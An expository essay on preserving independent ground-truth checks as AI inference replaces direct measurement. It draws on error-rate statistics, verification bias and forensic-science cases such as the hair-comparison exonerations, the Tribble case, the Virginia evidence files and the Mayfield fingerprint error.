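# Keeping independent ways to check AI when AI supplies most of the evidence

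## What it means to check an inference against ground truth

An electricity supplier can send a worker to read a household's meter, or have a computer estimate last month's use from past bills, the weather and the size of the house. The estimate costs next to nothing and is usually close. When it is badly off, the resident reads the meter and sends in the number, and the supplier corrects the bill. Now suppose the estimates get so good that the supplier stops installing meters. Most bills will still be about right, but a resident who gets a wrong one can check it only against another estimate.

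Many kinds of institutions are replacing direct measurement with inference by artificial intelligence (AI). Hospital software infers from an image whether a patient has cancer, police software infers whose face a camera recorded, and a language model infers for an economist what a million documents are about. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that AI can often do this work cheaply and at very large scale. They also warn that its errors are unlikely to be random noise that averages out over many cases. The errors depend on the training data, the choice of model and the wording of the instructions, and they shift with the inputs in ways that people predict poorly. Any institution that gives up direct measurement therefore has to ask what else could show that an inference is wrong.

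Inspecting an AI system is a weak way to check its inferences. An ordinary thermometer applies a fixed physical relation, and a technician can calibrate it against a known standard, but an AI system learns its relation from examples. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that calibration and validation may then measure its performance only on the kind of data the testers used. A new scanner or a different group of patients can raise the error rate while the output looks as reliable as before. A good test result at the time of purchase is therefore little evidence that the system will remain accurate, and the institution needs a way to check its outputs against the truth for as long as it uses the system.

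### Ground truth and error rates

*Ground truth* is the true answer against which an inference is checked. Testers establish it with a more direct method than the one they are testing, or know it because they built the test case. For example, a biopsy establishes the ground truth for checking a mammogram. A researcher who fires two bullets from one gun and gives them to an examiner already knows that they came from the same gun.

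Some methods are only somewhat more direct than others, and a method has to be shown to be reliable before it can serve as a reference. DNA analysis is now the usual reference for other forensic methods, but it was not reliable enough at first. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how this changed. When courts first heard DNA evidence in the late 1980s, people hailed it as infallible, but laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two patterns matched or for calculating how often a match would arise by chance. After DNA evidence proved inadmissible in a 1989 New York case, scientists from inside and outside forensics developed reliable methods.

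A *ground-truth channel* is a way for an institution to learn the truth about a case without relying on the system it is checking. The electricity meter is one, and so is a national cancer registry, which records the cancers that a screening programme missed as well as those it caught. A *raw record* is the original material behind an inference, such as a swab, a recording, a transaction log or a first draft. It may not reveal the truth today, but somebody can re-examine it later with a better method, which they couldn't do if the institution had kept only the conclusion.

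A yes-or-no method can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the method calls positive, and the *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives that it calls negative. Nobody can calculate either rate without ground truth, because that requires knowing which cases are actually positive or negative.

The choice of denominator also matters, particularly when a method is allowed to give no answer. PCAST imagines a method that returns 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. The errors make up 1% of all tests but 100% of the tests in which the method reached a conclusion. Jurors need the second figure, because prosecutors bring conclusive results to court.

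### Two checks that fail together

How much a second check protects against error depends on whether it is independent of the first. An *independent check* shares no data, method or expectations with the first, so the two are unlikely to fail together.

Two checks that each err in 5% of cases will both be wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000, if they fail independently. But if both rely on the same faulty input, such as a mislabeled swab, they can err in exactly the same cases. The second check would then catch none of the first one's errors, and both would be wrong in 5% of cases, or 500 in 10,000.

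Most real pairs of checks are only partly independent. Suppose each check errs in 5% of cases, including 2% in which a mislabelled sample fools both, and their remaining errors are independent. Both are then wrong in about 2.1% of cases, more than eight times the 0.25% expected if all their errors were independent. Mislabelled samples cause nearly all of these shared errors, so making either check more careful would hardly help. Someone would have to trace where the samples came from.

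Agreement between checks is a poor guide to their accuracy. Two independent yes-or-no checks with 5% error rates agree in 90.5% of cases. Two checks that share every error agree in all of them, so an institution that judged its safeguards by how often they agreed would choose the second pair, even though neither check can catch the other's errors. Some people make the same mistake about forensic evidence when they propose validating a method by having a second examiner repeat the work. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US federal judges, replies that such comparisons would mostly test whether a result is repeatable, not whether it is accurate.

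An independent check is meant to reveal disagreements, since each one marks a case in which somebody is wrong. Disagreements also cost money, because a third person has to settle them. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies of AI in double-reader or single-reader programmes, covering about a million screening examinations. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the number of first readings fell by half, but in two of the largest studies, both simulations, the number of cases that needed arbitration roughly quadrupled. This gives programmes a reason to tune the AI well, but it may also tempt them to tune it to agree with the radiologist.

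### Checking only the positives

An institution can keep an excellent way to check ground truth and still learn little from it if it checks only some of its cases, usually the positives. A flagged scan leads to a biopsy and a flagged transaction leads to an investigation, but no one checks the unflagged cases. The resulting distortion is called *verification bias*.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive. An AI system flags 90 cases, 80 of them correctly, and staff check only the flagged ones.

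| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Not flagged, never checked | 20 | 890 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The institution sees only the first row, where 80 of 90 flags (89%) are correct. It sees none of the misses because nobody looked at those cases, so it doesn't know that the false negative rate is 20%. If the AI got worse and missed 40 positives, but its flags stayed as accurate, the confirmation rate would still be 89%. The number of flags would drop, but a manager could easily mistake that for good news.

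The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. This is tedious because only about one in 45 of the 910 unflagged cases is positive. A random hundred would contain two positives on average, and roughly one time in ten it would contain none.

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. A hypothetical screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how much a test's accuracy can be misjudged even when doctors check a few negative results. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans; 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the patients biopsied in each group were typical of that group, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal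 scans were ill, so the scan caught only about 57% of all disease. This corrected estimate depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 cases instead of 5, it would be 77%.

Doctors often have decent reasons not to confirm negative results with the direct test, since it may be invasive and they cannot easily justify it for someone who seems well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them underwent angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on whether any sign of a clot appeared later, which is weaker ground truth.

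Researchers have also been slow to notice the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. The same bias affects evaluations of AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* covers thyroid research in which laboratories generally confirmed the diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons removed, so the reported performance of AI is probably too good. Of the 13 breast-screening studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, only seven used a cancer registry to follow up the women with negative screens. Their main result, that programmes with AI found as many cancers as programmes without it, is therefore good evidence about the cancers that screening found, but six of the studies provide little evidence about the cancers it missed.

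### What a clean test record proves

An institution can test its system properly, on cases with known answers, and find no errors even if the true error rate is above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result, which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 tests without an error, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

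PCAST's exact calculation supports the rule, giving bounds of about 3% after 100 clean tests and roughly 1 in 9 after 25. A tester would need about 30,000 clean results to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

The *n* in the rule is easy to overstate. Running 30 cases ten times each does not give 300 independent tests. Each error rate also has its own *n*, because only cases that are actually positive can reveal a false negative. If one case in ten is positive, 300 randomly drawn cases contain about 30 positives, and a perfect score on those is still consistent with a false negative rate of up to about 10%. The test cases must also resemble real ones for the bound to apply in practice.

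### Why the direct method disappears, and what forensic science recorded

Institutions tend to drop a direct method because it costs more and takes longer, and the AI is usually right. In the breast-screening studies, most programmes that let AI decide which mammograms needed a full human reading cut first readings by 44% to 70%, at a time when experienced readers are scarce. Checking a good system also looks wasteful. If the system errs once in 100 cases, 99 out of 100 checks only confirm what the staff already believed. Directly measuring a small random sample is much cheaper than measuring everything, and formulas can use the sample to correct the AI's totals, but even a small sample is easy to cut from a budget.

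Forensic science shows what can happen when inferences aren't checked against ground truth. For decades, courts trusted several forensic methods on the word of the people who practised them. DNA analysis later let laboratories re-examine stored evidence and find out who had been right. By 2016, PCAST reports, re-examination had exonerated 342 convicted defendants. Many of those convictions had relied partly on experts who wrongly told juries that a similarity between hairs, bullets, bitemarks or shoe treads tied the defendant to the crime with a high degree of certainty.

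The 342 DNA exonerations prove that errors happened but not how often, because DNA can reopen only cases in which someone kept biological material that bears on guilt. Error rates had to come from tests with known answers. The first well-designed test of firearms examiners, who had long described their accuracy as near-perfect, put their false positive rate at 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. For bitemarks, the false positive rates in the few available studies typically exceeded 10%, and examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

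Two US reviews shaped most later debate about forensic methods. Congress commissioned the first in 2005, and the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It also found a "notable dearth" of published studies on whether many of the methods worked at all.

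The second is the 2016 report by PCAST, which evaluated six methods of comparing features such as fingerprints and reviewed the case for a seventh. For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement, the council would accept only black-box studies as proof of validity. In these studies, many examiners receive cases with known answers, and researchers score their conclusions regardless of their reasoning. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, with a higher error rate than jurors would expect, while bitemark, footwear and firearms comparison did not.

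According to the National Academies' guide, the National District Attorneys Association thought validation studies unnecessary for methods based on experience, and the Justice Department argued in 2021 that black-box studies are not always needed. In 2017, PCAST had already replied to its early critics that none of them had identified another way to establish that a subjective method is accurate. The guide does not give judges another way either. Anyone who offers a subjective method in court must still show that it gets the right answer, and it is not clear how they could do that without testing it on cases where the right answer is known.

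## Hair comparison and the convictions that DNA testing overturned

For decades, forensic examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. Some of the crime-scene hairs stayed in storage, and years later DNA testing could show whether a hair had come from the person the examiner had linked to it.

Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) counted at least 129 people who were exonerated after being convicted partly on hair comparison evidence. They wrote *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* for the National Registry of Exonerations, an archive of known US exonerations. The 125 people whose cases they analysed had spent an average of more than 15 years in prison.

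### What an examiner could see

The examiner compared a hair from the crime scene with about 50 hairs from a known person, looking at more than 20 features. If the features were similar enough, the examiner called the hairs "consistent".

Hairs from a single head vary, so some examiners did not require any one hair in a person's sample to share every feature of the crime-scene hair. They accepted the crime-scene hair if its features fell within the range of the whole sample. This allowed for natural variation but also made it easier for the wrong person's sample to fit.

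A consistent result was harder to interpret. With blood types, an expert could tell the jury what share of the population had a given type. Nobody had such a figure for hair, so the suspect might be one of ten possible sources or one of ten million. A careful examiner could say only that the hair might have come from the suspect. Barry Gaudette, a leading researcher on hair comparison, took that position as early as 1976. Two former heads of the hair unit at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later said they had not been properly trained to tell jurors how often different people's hairs would appear to match.

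Cole and colleagues found six exoneration cases in which the examiner saw that the hairs were inconsistent but still refused to rule the defendant out. That inconsistency should at least have helped the defendant. In James Waller's case, the examiner testified that a proper comparison would practically require removing all of a person's hair, a standard under which no result could have cleared anyone.

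### Testing the same hairs again

The independent check came from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. Each cell contains many copies, so a laboratory can often recover it from a shed hair that has too little of the DNA used in ordinary testing. A clear difference in mitochondrial DNA shows that two hairs came from different people, but a match cannot identify one person, because maternal relatives share it and so do some unrelated people.

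Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 examinations of hairs that the FBI Laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had reported a microscopic association in 80 of them, and mitochondrial DNA testing ruled out nine of those associations (11%). The number of wrong associations may have been higher, since two people can share a mitochondrial type.

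The 11% is the share of reported associations that were wrong, not the false positive rate, so it depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect. If the police had submitted hairs from more innocent people, a larger share of the associations would have been wrong, even with equally careful examiners.

Earlier research had made such errors look very rare. In 1974, Gaudette reported nine indistinguishable pairs among 366,630 pairs of hairs, or about 1 in 40,700. At that rate, the FBI's 170 examinations would have produced about 0.2 false associations even if each had involved 50 separate comparisons between hairs from different people, but DNA testing found nine. Critics had already objected to Gaudette's methods, and the FBI's results are a good reason not to apply his figure to real cases.

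A slide presentation on the National Academies website defends hair comparison by analogy with blood typing. If a bloodstain and a suspect are both type A, and DNA later excludes the suspect, the blood typing was still correct. Likewise, two people's hairs may really look the same under a microscope. This is a fair defence of the examiners, and some of the nine exclusions may involve no mistake in the microscopy. It is a weak defence of the method, though. More careful examiners could make fewer mistakes, but distinguishing hairs that look alike requires a test that separates people better.

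The FBI had such a test by 1996. That year, according to NBC4 Washington's *D.C. Man's Murder Conviction Officially Overturned*, it stopped declaring matches on visual comparison alone. The change protected later defendants but did nothing for people already in prison. A systematic review of the older cases began only in 2012, ten years after Houck and Budowle published their results.

### Wrong associations and overstated ones

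The review followed the exonerations of three men whom juries had convicted partly on the testimony of three different FBI hair examiners. The FBI and the Justice Department carried it out with the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Innocence Project, an organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people. The reviewers read trial transcripts and laboratory reports to see whether examiners had claimed more than the science supported. They counted three kinds of statement as errors:

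- saying or implying that a hair came from one particular person and nobody else
- giving a probability, or calling a match rare, without valid statistics
- citing the number of hairs the examiner had compared over a career as evidence that the match was right

In April 2015, the four organisations announced their first results. Examiners had given testimony against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed so far, and it contained errors in 257 of them, or 96%. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) says that 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors, in testimony or in reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. By then, nine of the defendants had been executed, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. By 2018 the reviewers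 had read 484 transcripts and found errors in 450, or 93%.

The reviewers judged what examiners said about a match and did not test whether the hair came from the defendant. An examiner could exaggerate the importance of a correct association or describe a false one with suitable caution. These figures therefore do not show that more than nine in ten hair matches were wrong. Cole and colleagues point out that a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 100%.

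Many innocent people also went to prison after an expert said only that a hair was "similar" or "consistent". Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to 118 exoneration cases in which hair evidence had pointed to the defendant, and found the testimony acceptable in 63 (53%). They probably missed some exaggerations, because they lacked complete transcripts for most cases. Jurors may reasonably assume that an expert would not mention a similarity unless it meant something.

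The reviewers also read 1,729 laboratory reports and found errors in about half of them, a far lower rate than in the testimony. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible reason is pressure to win at trial. Testimony is also longer than a report, which leaves more room for error, and the reports may have come from different kinds of cases. Comparing each examiner's report with the same examiner's testimony would help settle the matter. But the FBI has not released the transcripts or even the names of the cases, so outside researchers cannot check the reviewers' judgements.

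### The hairs in the Tribble case

Santae Tribble's conviction involved both kinds of error. In 1978, somebody wearing a stocking mask killed John McCormick, a taxi driver, outside his home in Washington, DC. McCormick's wife saw the attacker through a window but could not identify him. A police dog found a stocking a block away, and the FBI later reported that a hair inside it matched Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics". The Washington Post (2012) reported that the rest of the prosecution's case was shaky and relied on two informants.

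The examiner testified that he had seen hairs from two people with the same characteristics "only on very rare occasions". The prosecutor then told the jury, with no data to support the number, that there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. The hair evidence swayed the jurors, one of whom told Michigan Public (2012) that she had come to suspect Tribble's witnesses of covering for him. Tribble was sentenced to 20 years to life and was paroled in 2003.

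In 2009, DNA testing cleared Donald Gates, who had also gone to prison partly because of FBI hair testimony. This led Tribble to contact Gates's lawyer, Sandra Levick of the local Public Defender Service, which obtained a court order to test the hairs from the stocking. In January 2012, mitochondrial DNA testing showed that none of the 13 hairs came from Tribble or his alleged accomplice. Twelve came from three other people, and one came from a dog.

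A judge later found "clear and convincing evidence" that Tribble was innocent. Two people's hairs can look alike even to a careful examiner, but that does not explain the dog hair, which FBI-trained examiners had disputed or missed, according to The Independent. The stocking had been in storage for more than 30 years. If someone had thrown it away, Tribble's lawyers could still have shown that the testimony was exaggerated, but not that the hairs belonged to other people.

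### Why exonerations do not give an error rate

By June 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 3,696 exonerations for all causes, according to the online *List of wrongful convictions in the United States*. Hair comparison had contributed to the wrongful conviction in about 4% of the 3,340 cases on record in July 2023. Among forensic methods, only the testing of blood and other body fluids, drug analysis and forensic pathology had contributed to more.

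These cases are not a random sample of wrongful convictions. Most exonerations require somebody to claim innocence, find help and obtain new evidence. DNA testing helped establish innocence in 82% of hair-comparison exonerations but only 17% of all exonerations. Sexual assault was the most serious charge in 42% of the hair cases and 10% of other exonerations, partly because rapists often leave material that a laboratory can test. An equally unreliable method that police used mostly in burglary cases might lead to hardly any exonerations.

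As with verification bias, the remedy is to test cases whether or not anyone has disputed them.

### The Virginia files

Virginia could do this because one of its scientists had kept samples of the evidence she tested. Mary Jane Burton worked for the state as a serologist from 1973 to 1987, testing blood and other body fluids. She attached cotton swab tips and small pieces of stained cloth to the worksheets in her case files. Her co-workers recalled that she used them in court to show jurors exactly what she had tested. The state destroyed almost all the other forensic evidence from those years, but her samples survived with the paperwork.

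The state laboratory discovered the samples in 2001 while looking into a prisoner's request for DNA testing. After tests of these samples led to several exonerations, the governor ordered the laboratory to test all eligible cases. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), a study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, describes how staff went through more than 534,000 files. About 3,000 contained physical evidence. Staff narrowed these to homicides and sexual assaults that ended in a conviction, which left 634 cases with 715 convictions.

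A private laboratory tested the samples whether or not the convicted person claimed innocence. Supervisors told the researchers that the state had assigned cases to its serologists without regard to difficulty, so Burton's cases should resemble other serious cases from the period. The researchers sorted the results as follows.

| DNA result | Convictions without a sexual assault | Convictions with a sexual assault |
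|---|---:|---:|
| No conclusion possible | 270 | 195 |
| Supported guilt | 7 | 187 |
| Excluded the person, but did not support exoneration | 11 | 7 |
| Excluded the person and supported exoneration | 5 | 33 |
| Total | 293 | 422 |

The 33 sexual-assault convictions in the fourth row are 8% of all 422, but 15% of the 227 in which DNA gave an answer. The 8% figure counts everyone with an inconclusive test as guilty. The 15% figure is a fair estimate for the whole group only if innocence was equally common in the cases that DNA could not resolve. For homicides without a sexual assault, too few tests gave an answer for the researchers to estimate a rate.

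Even a clear exclusion does not always mean that the person was innocent. The DNA might have come from a consensual partner, or from one of two attackers. Roman and colleagues had worked mainly from laboratory files, which often contained little about the crime. For a follow-up study, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (2017), Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues sought records from 56 courthouses. Based on these records, they decided that 14 of the exclusions no longer supported exoneration. In one case, two pieces of testimony could each explain why the man's DNA was missing. His co-defendant, who had pleaded guilty, testified that both of them took part in the rape, and a urologist testified that the man might have been impotent at the time.

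The revised count was 29 convictions out of 231, or 12.6%. Adjusting for differences between the cases that DNA could resolve and those it could not lowered the estimate to 11.6%. Walsh and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, since some of the remaining people may have been guilty. Their caution was justified because, for 15 of the 31 convictions across all crime types that still counted as supporting exoneration, the researchers had found either no court file or nothing in it that bore on the question.

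The researchers had also added five earlier exonerations based on Burton's samples. These cases would have belonged in the study if the laboratory had not already tested them. Including them would inflate the estimate if earlier tests had also confirmed other people's guilt and those cases were missing from the study, but they found no sign of that.

Gross (2017), in *Comment*, a response published by the Registry, suggested that Virginia may also have obtained many convictions without sending any evidence to the state laboratory. If a smaller share of those defendants were innocent, the wrongful conviction rate for all rape and murder cases would be lower than 11.6%. Gross thought the rate for serious felonies across the United States was probably between 1% and 5%. He also noted that police now routinely use DNA to rule out innocent rape suspects before trial, so the Virginia figure is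 a poor guide to rape convictions today. Most crimes leave no DNA to test, so innocent suspects in those cases lack this protection.

In 2023, the podcast *Admissible* aired a former colleague's allegation that Burton had altered test results. The DNA exclusions do not prove this, because honest blood typing fails to exclude many innocent people. About 45% of the population has type O blood and 41% has type A. But the allegation matters for the Urban Institute's estimate, because if Burton's errors helped to convict innocent people, her cases would contain more wrongful convictions than her colleagues' cases, even if the state had assigned them all at random. Other scientists can also check her work using the samples she saved.

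Keeping the evidence cost very little, while people exonerated in hair-comparison cases across the country have received about $350 million in compensation. A proper evidence store costs more than tape and folders, and it may have to last for decades. Marvin Grimm Jr. pleaded guilty in 1976 to killing a three-year-old boy in Richmond, Virginia. In June 2024, after DNA testing, a state appeals court ruled that he was innocent. If Virginia had kept evidence only for people who contested their guilt at trial, there might have been no evidence left to test in his case.

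### Bite marks leave less to retest

A bite mark usually leaves less for a later method to examine than a hair does. The injury heals or the body decays, and often only photographs or casts remain. If somebody swabbed the skin for saliva, a laboratory may be able to test the swab for DNA. Otherwise, even a better reading of the photographs depends on someone's judgement about the shape of a bruise.

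Charles McCrory was convicted in Alabama in 1985 of murdering his wife. Segura and Smith (2026), in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*, report that the only evidence connecting him to the crime was a supposed bite mark on her body, which a state expert had matched to his teeth. On September 21, 2026, a federal judge, R. Austin Huffaker Jr., overturned the conviction, calling bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable" and "nothing more than rank speculation".

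The DNA results in Tribble's case showed that the hairs belonged to other people. Huffaker's ruling rests instead on the weakness of bite-mark analysis. Discrediting that method removes the main evidence against McCrory, but it cannot show who made the mark or whether it was a bite. Huffaker gave Alabama six months to retry McCrory or release him. In October, the state's attorney general asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison at the end of that month.

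## Fingerprint examiners: the Mayfield error and blind testing

A latent print is the faint, often smudged mark that a finger leaves on an object. Fingerprint examiners compare it with clean prints from a known person and decide whether the same finger made both. Laboratories could check the hairs with DNA, but they can rarely do this with a latent print, so they rely on a second examiner. In 2004, despite this safeguard, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a terrorist attack in Spain.

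### The print on the blue bag

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. In a stolen van near one of the stations, Spanish police found detonators in a plastic bag that had two usable fingerprints on it. They sent digital images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

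Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one of the prints and had a computer search for similar prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Green concluded that the fourth candidate on one list was the source. That candidate was the left index finger of Mayfield, whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager. Green then stopped comparing the other candidates, as was the laboratory's usual practice. According to the Inspector General's chronology, Green had seen only an identification number and which finger it was, so Mayfield's background could not have swayed him at this stage.

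FBI policy required a second examiner to verify the identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief who had already told Green that the match looked good, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, as the verifier. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on the computer's copies. On March 19, he agreed with Green.

The upper left of the print contained clear details that appeared nowhere on Mayfield's inked prints, and Wieners later said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed the area to a separate touch, and Wieners accepted the explanation. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and also noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had, and the other may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

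FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock. They learned that he was Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They secretly searched his home and office but found nothing connecting him to the bombings, and his passport had expired. They looked for explanations that fit the fingerprint instead of doubting it: Mayfield might have travelled under a false name, or touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain.

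On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". They used that word whenever a comparison did not end in an identification, so FBI staff were unsure whether it meant "not his finger" or only "not certain". Green and Wieners looked at the print again and stood by their conclusion. Wieners then flew to Madrid with enlarged charts. The Spanish examiners told him that they found eight similarities, but that the upper left did not match and the ridges at the bottom had a different shape. Wieners left expecting them to change their minds. Two Spanish officials remembered agreeing only to take another look.

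In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee, and on May 6 agents arrested him as a material witness, someone a court may detain to secure testimony. The sworn statement to the judge described a "100% identification" that both Massey and Wieners had verified. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail, at first locked in a cell for 22 hours a day.

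The judge ordered the government to give the print to an outside expert. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, formerly of the San Francisco police laboratory, from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI they had found the real source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. In April, several suspects had blown themselves up during a police raid near Madrid, and investigators had found papers with Daoud's name in the wreckage. His fingerprints were on file because of an immigration violation. His right middle finger matched the print, including its upper left part, and his right thumb matched the second print on the bag.

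Mayfield went home the next day, and on May 24 the court dismissed the case and the FBI apologised. The laboratory took longer to accept the Spanish result. After working through the night, four of its examiners declared the print of "no value" for identifying anyone, and Green still thought parts of it fitted Mayfield better. The laboratory issued a report naming Daoud only later.

### Why the examiners' agreement was worth so little

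Green, Massey, Wieners and Moses all attributed the print to Mayfield, but their checks were far from independent. They all examined the same image, using much the same method, and the last three knew Green's conclusion.

The two men's fingerprints were also unusually alike. In assessing the causes of the error, the Inspector General counted as many as ten features that examiners used first to identify Mayfield and later to identify Daoud. The computer had picked Mayfield because of this resemblance, since a search of millions of prints finds the closest look-alikes as well as any true match. The same resemblance could mislead anyone who compared the two prints afterwards.

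The FBI examiners then marked five further features on the latent print that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, which made the resemblance to Mayfield's print look stronger than it was. These features were in blurred or ambiguous areas, and none was among the seven that Green had marked before the search. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print to features in the unclear one. If examiners recorded every feature in writing before seeing any candidate print, such revisions would be easier to spot.

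The effect of Massey's knowing Green's answer is less clear. An international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI after the error called the later examinations "tainted", but the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and colleagues said that he would not let another examiner's opinion influence him. Wieners, by contrast, admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him. The judge was told that Wieners had verified the match, but he had not carried out a full examination of his own.

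The Inspector General also pointed out that Moses reached the same conclusion without working for the FBI. That makes pressure from colleagues a less likely explanation, but expectation could still have influenced him. Moses later recalled that, after seeing eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew which answer he was checking. The resemblance between the prints might have misled him anyway, and the two influences cannot be separated in this case.

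The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer and rejected it, but they worked for a different institution and had found it odd from the start that an American's print should turn up among those of local suspects. They also had the bag itself, so they could check that no fold in the plastic explained the gap in the print. Their dissent alone did not change the FBI's mind. That also took a match to another man's finger and evidence from the raid that had nothing to do with Green's search.

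Wieners told investigators that since becoming a unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were careful enough to make no mistakes a verifier could catch, or that verifiers tended to agree with them regardless. Disagreements also went to a supervisor, who might have to decide that a colleague was wrong, and in Mayfield's case Green was himself a supervisor.

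The panel recommended *blind verification*, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. If the laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess the conclusion even without seeing the paperwork. The laboratory therefore has to include exclusions and undecided cases, which requires many more second examinations.

### Black-box studies of fingerprint examiners

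No one can calculate an error rate from a single mistake. An FBI committee that reviewed the science after the Mayfield case recommended testing examiners on prints with known sources, and the FBI and the research company Noblis later did so.

PCAST, the presidential science council, later demanded such tests, which are known as black-box studies. The National Institute of Justice (2022), the Justice Department's research agency, compares them to validating software. The researchers collect the prints themselves, so they know which pairs are *mated*, meaning from the same finger, and which are *nonmated*. Each examiner decides whether a latent print is good enough to use and, if so, chooses between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. A false positive is an identification of a nonmated pair, and a false negative is an exclusion of a mated one.

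In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 working examiners about 100 pairs each, drawn from a pool of 520 mated and 224 nonmated pairs. They chose the nonmated pairs by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for difficult look-alikes, which made the test relevant to errors like the one in the Mayfield case. The examiners had several weeks to finish and worked without a verifier.

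The 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, or about 1 in 680. False exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs. Of the examiners, 85% made at least one false exclusion, although 65% of participants had said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training. Their ordinary work had given them little chance to discover these errors. Confidence did not rule out error, since examiners had rated 13 of the 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious.

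No two examiners made the same false identification, so blind verification would probably have caught all six. The false exclusions overlapped more. If examiners' errors were independent, two of them would both wrongly exclude a mated pair about 0.56% of the time (0.075 × 0.075). Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, which is higher because some pairs were more misleading than others. A blind second examination would still catch most false exclusions, but it would miss about 50% more than if errors were independent.

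The FBI has since replaced its search system with a larger one that is better at finding similar prints, which could make false identifications more likely. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They gave each of 156 examiners 20 pairs of prints from the same source and 80 from different sources, drawn from searches of the new system.

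| Examiner's answer | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no sign that the new system had increased the rate of false identifications. Again, no two examiners made the same false identification, but other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions.

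The 0.2% is the share of nonmated pairs that examiners wrongly identified as matches, not the chance that an identification is wrong. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) lists 2,830 responses to mated pairs and 11,394 to nonmated ones. That works out to roughly 1,770 correct identifications and 23 false ones, so about 1 identification in 78 was wrong. That proportion depends on the mix of mated and nonmated pairs. If the true source is missing from the database, every candidate is nonmated and any identification is false.

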